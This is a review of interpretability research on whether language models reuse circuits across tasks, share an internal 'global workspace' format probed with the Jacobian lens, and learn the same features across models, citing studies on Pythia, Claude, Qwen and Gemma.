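Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same circuit for one task when the words change. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in Pythia's training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They searched for the circuit, a set of edges, three times per condition in each of five Pythia models.

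They compared the circuits in two ways. The *universal share* is the percentage of a circuit's edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. *Transfer efficiency* measures whether the edges found in only one condition are specialised. They started with the universal edges alone, added the edges found only for one condition, such as rare words, and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average improvement on the other conditions divided by the improvement on the edges' own condition, so it would be close to zero if the edges were specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own condition and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97 per cent.

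| Pythia model | Edges in the model | Edges in a circuit (approx.) | Universal share | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1,324 | 400 | 73.7% | 81.4% |
| 160 million | 11,467 | 1,400 | 50.7% | 92.6% |
| 410 million | 80,581 | 3,500 | 36.4% | 96.4% |
| 1 billion | 10,009 | 900 | 38.9% | 94.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 80,581 | 2,300 | 27.2% | 97.0% |

The edges that seem to belong to one kind of word help almost equally with all kinds, even though larger models look much more specialised when judged by the universal share alone.

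The likely explanation is that larger models have more alternative routes for the same computation, and that the search chooses among them almost arbitrarily. About 70 per cent of the edges recurred in all three searches with words from the same band in Pythia-70M, but only 21 to 27 per cent did in Pythia-1.4B. Even so, a circuit from one Pythia-1.4B search worked just as well on the prompts from another.

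To check that their test could detect real specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two separate methods, looking up the answer in the prompt and recalling it from a memorised table. Transfer efficiency was about −6 per cent, so edges specific to one method did not help with the other.

### Why five models cannot settle the trend

The universal share falls a lot, but not every time parameter count rises. It is slightly higher in Pythia-1B than in Pythia-410M, although Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters and only an eighth as many edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that size, shape, accuracy and the number of alternative routes vary together across these models, and that five models are too few to separate their effects.

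The rise in transfer efficiency is less certain because much of it comes from Pythia-70M, which was only 30 to 67 per cent accurate on the task, depending on the words used. The other four models were at least 92.9 per cent accurate, and their transfer efficiency ranges only from 92.6 to 97.0 per cent.

The result also depends on the kind of ablation. The figures in the table come from replacing the activity on excluded edges with activity from a corrupted prompt. With average activity instead, transfer efficiency was 86.6 per cent in the smallest model and 65.7 per cent in the largest. That comparison has a problem too, because the universal edges alone achieved almost nothing in the three largest models under this ablation. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, transfer efficiency was between 94 and 99 per cent and did not rise steadily with model size.

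Testing whole components instead of individual connections can make larger models look more unified than they are. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if any of its connections is in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this, the accuracy of the universal edges rose by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B. From this test alone, researchers could wrongly conclude that a small common core does the whole task in the larger model, when that core needs many other connections.

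### Building circuits from other circuits

Models could also reuse circuits by combining those for simpler tasks to do a complicated one, which would require few new parts. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) tested this with operations that edit strings. According to Li and Subramani, the study found that similar operations had overlapping circuits, and that combinations of these circuits could represent more complex operations. This goes further than counting shared parts, because it tests what the circuits can do together. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study compared whole components and also found parts specific to each operation.

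Bayat Makou and colleagues also describe two studies of Llama 2 7B, a larger model than any in their own work. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found that the model used some of the same components to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months, and they found similar sharing in GPT-2 Small. Dutta and colleagues (2024) studied the steps of written reasoning. They selected attention heads only for their role in continuing patterns, and these heads alone kept more than 90 per cent of the accuracy on every kind of step. Both results suggest substantial reuse at 7 billion parameters. But the tasks in each study are closely related, so they provide little evidence about reuse between tasks as different as arithmetic and grammar.

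### Whether overlap predicts performance

If overlap between circuits reflects real sharing, it should help predict where a model succeeds. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models did the same addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent in digits, 36.4 in English, 17.9 in Spanish and 6.8 in Italian.

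For each format, the researchers found the 1 per cent of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. They did this by comparing the model's response to a problem such as 44 + 22 with its response to 44 − 22. The usual method finds neurons that favour the correct answer, but a model that is mostly wrong may not be using those neurons.

The average overlap with the digit circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. These figures are low, but random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005. Formats with more overlap also had higher accuracy. Across the 13 models, overlap correlated with accuracy at 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though the Italian correlation was not statistically significant.

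The correlation across models could have another cause, since better models might also differ in size, data and design. Comparing problems within a single model avoids this. In nearly every model, the digit circuit contributed more to the English problems the model got right than to those it got wrong, with a median correlation of 0.38. The model was almost always wrong when the circuit contributed very little, and more likely to be right when it contributed a lot, though it still made many mistakes. This makes sense if the digit circuit is necessary but not sufficient.

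De Varda and colleagues say they do not know why overlap predicts accuracy or what the shared neurons compute. In Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty about the next token predicted success about as well as the circuit did in English, and much better than the circuit did in Spanish.

Another arithmetic study suggests that the most important neurons are the most widely shared. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons that a model uses for symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems. Overlap was highest for a small set of top-ranked neurons and fell as the study included less important ones. Chance overlap would have risen as the sets grew, so chance probably doesn't explain the shared core. This fits the earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition features in plain sums and in other contexts.

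Researchers can also choose parts of a model using one kind of prompt and test them on another. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen chose eight attention heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated symbols. These heads affected how the balance between "yes" and "no" changed with the number of each symbol. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, some indicating that an item was open and others that it was closed, and asked which state had more support. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

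But both kinds of prompt required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may help to choose between "yes" and "no" without comparing amounts. Reuse was also limited among the symbol prompts. When all the symbols of one kind came first, ablating a single head removed 91 per cent of the effect of the counts. When the order was reversed, ablating twelve heads removed only 66 per cent.

### The narrow range of sizes

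Very little of this evidence measures cross-task reuse over a wide range of model sizes. The studies with the widest ranges compared words or formats within one task, or analysed each task separately. The studies that compared different tasks mostly used one model or a few of similar size. Li and Subramani, who tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, warn that their results may not hold in larger models. A model with more capacity might have a distinct circuit for each task that stays consistent across prompts.

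Li and Subramani also provide some evidence on scale, in the sense of training computation. They followed OLMo 2 1B through about 4 trillion tokens of training. Components recurred most across a task's prompts in the first 32 billion tokens, and less later. But the model's accuracy was near chance on most tasks until late in training, and they measured consistency within each task, not sharing between tasks.

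The comparison of language and arithmetic circuits, which included Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, comes closest to a direct test. It found no simple relationship between model size and how tasks grouped together, but the largest of these models is less than five times the size of the smallest.

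## Do many circuits read from one shared internal format?

Circuits that have no parts in common can still use the same format to pass results to one another. All the components of a transformer communicate through the residual stream. If every circuit that identifies France as the subject of a text adds the same direction to the stream, any later circuit that needs the country can use that direction, regardless of which circuit added it. Ten circuits that identify countries and ten that answer questions about them would then need only twenty connections, one between each circuit and the shared format, rather than the up to one hundred separate pairings they would need with private formats.

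A shared internal format would be a strong kind of generality, because one representation would serve many operations, including combinations that rarely or never appeared in training. It would also help researchers, who could follow a model's intermediate results without first tracing every circuit that uses them.

Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, explains why a model might develop a shared format. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at the word "Jordan", before the text shows which fact will matter. Later circuits might use "basketball" to name a sport or to predict that a news story will mention a stadium, so representing it with one consistent direction is efficient. But if only one circuit produces a concept and only one other circuit uses it, the two can use a format that other circuits don't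 share. On this argument, a shared format would carry only some of what a model computes.

The main evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. In neuroscience, a "global workspace" is a small store of information that many systems in the brain can use.

### The Jacobian lens

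Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, is based on a table of sensitivities called a Jacobian. The table gives the change in each number of the final layer's residual stream when one slightly changes each number at an earlier layer. For every layer ℓ, they averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, over all token positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

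J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. To interpret an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply W_U, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which rank words by how strongly the activation inclines the model to say them, on average across contexts. In a single prompt, a direction might promote "Paris" only because of the question at the end, but averaging over a thousand prompts mostly cancels such effects. An older tool, the *logit lens*, leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly, which assumes that all layers represent words in the same way as the last one.

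The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions can describe any activation. The researchers therefore defined the *J-space* more narrowly, as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

In the middle layers, the lens often lists words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt *The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is*, it lists "spider". To test whether the model uses this intermediate result, the researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6 instead of 8.

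### One country in four questions

If many circuits read from a common format, the same change should work in many tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test of this in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave the model several unfinished sentences about France and swapped the direction for "France" with the direction for "China" in each. In the four examples listed, the model's answer for the capital changed from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Chinese, the continent from Europe to Asia, and the currency to the yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

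The swaps worked best for countries, however. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran 192 of them, 48 each for countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words. Across the three categories other than countries, it worked in 34 of 144 trials, or 24 per cent.

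Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the lens. This may be because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because it uses a shared format for them that doesn't line up with the directions for "two" or "three".

Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by first getting 21 and then 42. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The later steps therefore used 63 differently depending on which intermediate result it replaced. Replacing 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

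Swapping countries might work only because the direction for "France" contains a little of the direction for "Paris", so that the swap directly inserts the new answer. To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate result or the answer in two-step questions like the one about the spider. Swapping the intermediate result took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate result before it has computed the answer.

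They also found directions for intermediate results without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a part outside it. Swapping only the part inside changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping only the part outside changed it on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when they held the part inside at its original value. Later steps therefore depend mainly on the part inside the J-space, even though most of what the model represents about a concept is outside it.

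### Evidence from the weights

If many components use this format, the model's weights should amplify its directions more than others. The researchers fed individual directions into the MLP blocks and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, the blocks amplified J-lens directions about 10 times as much as random directions. For the directions in which single neurons write, the amplification was about the same as for random directions. This test is only a first approximation, because an MLP block never receives one direction by itself in normal use.

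Some attention heads also relay J-space content from one token to another. The researchers selected the top 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers, based on how strongly each head passes on J-lens directions and whether it keeps them distinct. After they ablated these heads, 67 per cent of the top 25 words in the lens stayed in the top 25 at the layers with the largest effect, compared with 86 per cent after ablating random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for random heads. These heads therefore matter much more for the contents of the J-space than for ordinary text prediction.

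The format has a small capacity. From about a third of the way through the model to shortly before the output, around 25 J-lens directions are active at a typical position, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations. The 25 directions don't each represent a separate idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the top 25 at any point across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. With a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. The model was probably representing the category through its members.

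Sparse autoencoders give a similar result. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, at most about 15 per cent of their features line up with the J-space. Many of the others have narrow functions, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation.

### Tasks that survive without the J-space

To find out what depends on the shared format, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a band of middle layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, so that the removal would affect its intermediate results and not its ability to produce an answer. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

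Five tasks were almost unaffected, even when the band was at its widest: answering multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on seven others: two-step reasoning, decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating, and writing sonnets. The last two tasks used the same mathematics problems, with and without written working. The model did much better with written working, presumably because it could look up intermediate results in its own text.

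A model can also use information for a task without using the J-space copy of it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task. The lens listed "Spanish" in every case, so finding a concept in the J-space does not show that the task depends on that copy.

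The shared format therefore covers a small part of the computation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a model needs it when a result must be available to different operations depending on the context, and bypasses it in routine processing. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which category a new task will fall into. For example, recalling a fact seems routine, yet the ablation did great damage to trivia answers and almost none to answers to multiple-choice questions.

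### Whether the format depends on scale

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues write in their limitations section that they do not know how the J-space "scales with model size". Smaller models might have an equally rich J-space, a proportionally smaller one, a less reliable one, or none.

Their comparisons between Claude models offer only a hint. On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate result worked in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5, with no further improvement in the more capable Opus 4.5. If each question counted once, that would be 27 successes against 35, and chance could easily explain part of the gap. In another test, the models had to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, and the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. The researchers give no parameter counts, and the models may differ in training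 as well as size.

Nanda, whom Anthropic had asked to review the study, tried to replicate it with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The lens found intermediate results in the multilingual and misspelling tests, and swaps worked in the multilingual test. Swaps had a weak effect on which item the model said it had thought of. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model's weaker abilities.

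On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate result. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. A model could complete *The capital city of the country that makes champagne is* by combining a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities, without first identifying France. If so, changing the answer by swapping the intermediate result would not be evidence of a two-step computation. Nanda still considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence in Claude convincing, particularly where the intermediate steps of a calculation appear in the expected order. The replication makes it less likely that the format is specific to Claude, but it does not measure the effect of model size.

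In July 2026, an independent researcher tested five much smaller models, with between 124 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model got the same 90 two-step questions, and the researcher tried swapping the intermediate result only on questions the model had answered correctly.

| Model | Correct answers (of 90) | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 15 | 0 of 15 |
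| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 8 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 28 | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, before fine-tuning | 37 | 18 of 37 (49%) |

The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the families. If swaps worked as often in GPT-2 as in the Qwen3 models overall (44 per cent), the probability of 22 failures in a row would be about three in a million. Performance on the questions does not explain it either, since the larger GPT-2 model answered more of them correctly than the smallest Qwen3 model. Fine-tuning is not necessary for swaps to work, because the model without it had the highest success rate. This agrees with the evidence from Claude, where the J-space was present before fine-tuning.

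The results don't rule out an effect of model size, although the researcher concluded that modern pretraining matters and the number of parameters does not. The larger GPT-2 model is smaller than the smallest Qwen3 model, so a threshold somewhere between 355 and 600 million parameters would produce the same result. The two families also differ in data, design and tokenizer, a common problem when trying to separate the effects of size and model family. Within Qwen3, eight questions are too few to show whether the rate changes with size. The test does show that a model with 600 million parameters can have intermediate results that respond to these swaps.

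The swaps could also have failed in GPT-2 because the Jacobian lens gives poor directions there, in which case the failure would not show that GPT-2 lacks a shared format. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on LessWrong, compares the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, and more data did not help. However, which lens does better can depend on the test. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the layers, but better at finding intermediate results.

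### What the lens selects and what it misses

Differences in vocabulary also make models harder to compare, because the lens can find only concepts whose names are single tokens. It lists "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot", and swaps become less reliable as names get longer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built an experimental version for whole words. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with this version could change an answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the original lens could not do using the first fragments of the two names.

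Nanda points out that some Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary represent whole phrases. When Qwen read puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text, the lens listed several tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean". Suppressing the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun, although Nanda calls the finding preliminary. A model without such tokens in its vocabulary could represent the same thing without the lens detecting it, so a difference in J-space size between two models partly reflects their vocabularies.

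An account from October 2026 describes mathematically which directions the lens favours. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength of a direction v in the averaged Jacobian is the product of three quantities:

strength(v) = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first, a, is the average size of the change in the output caused by a small change in the activation along v. The second, ρ_τ, is 1 if the effect is the same at every later token and lower if the effects partly cancel. The third, ρ_c, measures agreement across contexts in the same way. If one direction has an average effect of 10, with ρ_τ = 0.9 and ρ_c = 0.8, its strength is the product, 7.2. Another direction has twice the effect and the same ρ_τ, but its ρ_c is only 0.1 because the effect depends heavily on context. Its strength is 1.8, so the lens favours the first direction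 even though the second usually changes the output more.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained to track several hidden variables. They varied how long each variable lasted, how fast it changed or how much its meaning depended on context, and correctly predicted how the lens would rank the variables in almost every case.

None of the three quantities depends on how much variance a direction explains, so the figure of less than 10 per cent is what one might expect from this tool and does not measure the J-space's importance. The theory also means that some of the apparent generality comes from the method, because averaging over contexts selects directions that act the same way in many of them. The swaps between countries are better evidence of a shared format. The lens selects for a consistent effect on the output, but one swap produced "Beijing", "Chinese"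 or "Asia" depending on the question.

Ostrow and colleagues also measured the three quantities in four open models. In Qwen3-14B, which they describe as the larger model, all three dropped much more steeply from the strongest to the weaker directions. They suggest that larger models may confine this kind of content to fewer dimensions, but they did not analyse how the quantities change with scale.

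## Do different models learn the same features?

The J-space is evidence that many circuits inside one model share a format. Describing that format, or any single feature, is more useful if other models have it too. Some researchers study how much models have in common by comparing how the models arrange a whole collection of inputs, and others try to match individual features between models.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

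Comparing how models arrange their representations led Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) to propose, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and better models of either should recover more of the world that produced both.

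Huh and colleagues gave three reasons why scale should make models' representations converge. First, fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so learning more tasks narrows the possibilities. Second, if there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to come close to it. Third, neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and the researchers suggest that this tendency grows with size. Without this tendency, a large model might use its extra capacity for a complicated representation that no other model has.

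They also worked out what the models might converge on in an idealised world, where every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence and no information is lost. Suppose a network learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Its vectors f(a) and f(b) for two observations will then satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If chance would bring them together once in 10,000 observations and they actually occur together once in 1,000, the logarithm is log 10, or about 2.3. Pictures and sentences record the same events in this world, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that this could limit convergence.

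To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar activations in a vision model. They then found the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption in a language model. The score, called *mutual nearest-neighbour alignment*, is the average share of the ten that the two lists have in common. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores, and so did better vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They left open whether 0.16 reflects weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

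### Retests of the hypothesis

Other studies have used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, not just the nearest ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One cause is that larger models have longer vectors. For unrelated random vectors, the CKA score grows roughly with d/n, where d is the vector length and n is the number of items. The other cause is that larger models have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, while two 40-layer models give 1,600.

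Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recomputing the best score each time. If c is the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is (observed − c)/(1 − c), or zero if the observed score is below c. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour alignment stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

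In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the two measures in this comparison differ in two ways at once: nearest-neighbour alignment is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they joined all 1,024 items into the network of links with the smallest total length, then counted the links that each pair of models shared. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with nearest-neighbour alignment, and it tended to rise with model size.

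When You and colleagues gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed, both the local and global scores fell. At one setting, where a 10 per cent difference in length reduces a link's credit to about 0.39, they fell to 39 and 35 per cent of their original values. A stricter rule was bound to lower the scores, but it also made them rise less steeply with model size. Larger models therefore seem to have more similar relations between items, but there is much less evidence that the distances between items converge.

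A more basic problem is the small number of items. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. With millions of pictures, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car seen from the same angle, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection to 15 million items, and the alignment of one vision model with one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score for pictures and text stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the collection. This suggests that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

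The link with capability also depends on how fine the comparison is. When the comparison used a million items and ten neighbours, stronger language models no longer aligned better with vision models. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test on 55 language models, including recent ones. Alignment scores stopped rising as models improved on reasoning benchmarks, although the trend partly continued for two older measures of language prediction. The researchers kept the vision models fixed, so improving both kinds of model together might give a different result.

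Most of this evidence concerns pictures and text, which contain different information. Language models are much more similar to one another. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models arranged descriptions of pictures from the same category and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

### Why similar geometry does not mean the same features

Two models can have the same distances between all their inputs and still use different features. Suppose one model represents a rectangle by its height h and width w, and another by (h + w)/√2 and (w − h)/√2. The distance between any two rectangles is the same in both models, because the second pair of numbers is a rotation of the first. But a circuit that uses the first number would be using the height in one model and a measure of overall size in the other. A researcher would have to know the rotation to use a catalogue of one model's features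 on the other.

Similar geometry is even weaker evidence that two models use the same algorithm. Both might arrange sums by the size of the answer, even if one looks up answers in a memorised table and the other adds digit by digit. The geometry also doesn't show what later layers do with the result.

Overall similarity scores also depend mostly on the features that vary most. In one of Koepke and colleagues' tests, the agreement between vision and language models was 0.75 when they kept only the three main directions of variation, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. A feature that is active in one text in a million would hardly affect such a score. The scores can also understate similarity, because superposition can make two networks with the same features look different.

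*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing, because the similarity may come from a spurious correlation. For example, if most pictures of cows also show grass, one model might group them by the animal and another by the background. The choice of test inputs therefore matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that model capacity is unlikely to fully explain alignment, because every measured representation depends on the input data as well as the model.

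### Matching features between models

Early work on language models compared neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starts and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal by their definition. Like the count of Rosetta neurons, this figure leaves out features spread over many neurons.

Wang and colleagues compared neurons with dictionary features in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which learned from the same collection of text. Unlike a transformer such as Pythia, Mamba has no attention heads and instead updates a running summary of the text at each token. For each neuron or feature in Pythia, the researchers found the highest correlation with any neuron or feature in Mamba over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.291 for neurons and 0.681 for features. More than a quarter of the Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95.

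To interpret the figure of 0.681, Wang and colleagues made two easier comparisons. In one, they matched Pythia with a version trained from a different random start. In the other, they kept the same Pythia model and retrained only the sparse autoencoders.

| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The autoencoders only | 0.806 |
| The random start of the model, and the autoencoders | 0.725 |
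| The design of the model, its random start, and the autoencoders | 0.681 |

A perfect match would score 1, so the comparison with Mamba falls short by 0.319. Retraining the autoencoders accounts for 0.194 of this, a different random start for 0.081, and the change of design for 0.044. These effects may not simply add up, and the Mamba comparison had an advantage because Mamba has twice as many layers in which to find a match. Still, for these two models, design seems to make little difference to which features an autoencoder finds. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also held for versions with 2.8 billion parameters.

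Simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark, matched best. Features for broader themes correlated less, even when they seemed to mean the same thing, because one model's feature might respond more strongly to some examples than the other's. A correlation threshold can therefore make models look less similar in their abstract features than they are. If larger models had more abstract features, their average correlation could fall even if all the features were shared.

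Wang and colleagues also looked at how transformers and Mamba continue a repeated pattern, predicting "B" after "A" when "A" was followed by "B" earlier in the text. In a transformer, one attention head records which token came before each token, and another uses this record to find what followed the earlier "A". Mamba combines "A" and "B" one token after "B", stores the result in its running summary, and retrieves it when "A" appears again. The algorithms are similar even though no component in one model corresponds exactly to a component in the other.

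### Matching across model sizes

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) included models of different sizes in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked whether features relate to each other in the same way in two models, even if the features themselves point in different directions. They paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no shared word among their top five tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 20 per cent of pairs usually remained.

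The researchers compared the remaining features with two measures. SVCCA finds combinations of directions in one model that correlate with combinations in the other, while representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between features. Between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195. When they paired the same kinds of features at random, the scores were 0.009 and 0.0004.

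Groups of related features also had similar arrangements. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. But 21 features for countries in the first and second generations of Gemma scored 0.39, which was not significantly above chance.

The comparison with random pairings shows that the similarity is real, but only for a selected fifth of the features. Lan and colleagues say that removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably. Their result therefore supports the idea that models of different sizes share a core of features, but it does not measure how much of either model lies outside that core.

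### Different dictionaries for the same model

The main objection to this work is that the tool used to find the features gives varying results. Paulo and Belrose studied this problem in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025). *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper as evidence that separately trained autoencoders disagree on most features even when only their random starting values differ.

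This seems to conflict with the average correlation of 0.806 that Wang and colleagues found for retrained autoencoders. One reason may be that their measure is lenient. Each feature is paired with its best match in any layer, and several features can have the same match. The average can also be high despite many poor matches if a large group of matches is near-perfect.

If two dictionaries for the same model differ, a feature with no match in another model may be missing only from that model's dictionary, not from the model itself. Finding a match is therefore better evidence than failing to find one. Researchers comparing models of several sizes would need to retrain the autoencoders at each size to check how much the dictionaries vary, because they might vary more for larger models. Without that check, less stable dictionaries would make features look less universal.

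### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one for several models. They used Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from different developers and split text into tokens differently. A program first finds stretches of text that end at a token boundary in all four models. At each of these points, the method works as follows:

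1. Each model's own encoder turns its activations into strengths for the same list of 32,768 features.
2. The strengths are put on a common scale and added together, and the top 128 features are selected for all four models. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model selects them alone.
3. Each model's own decoder reconstructs its activations from the selected features, using that model's own strengths.
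4. Each decoder also has to reconstruct its model's activations from the strengths of the other three models.

The last step pushes each dictionary entry towards the same meaning in every model, though the entry can still be a different direction in each one because the decoders are separate. Since entries are sometimes selected using one model alone, researchers can later use the dictionary without running all four models.

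When each model selected its own features from the shared dictionary, those features explained an average of 80.3 per cent of the variance in activations, slightly less than the 83.1 per cent explained by separate autoencoders. Each model selected 128 features per token, and on a typical token 59 of these were common to all four models, whereas chance would produce practically no overlap. Those 59 alone explained 72.5 per cent of the variance, about nine tenths of what all 128 explained. The strength of a feature also correlated between models, with a typical correlation of 0.785.

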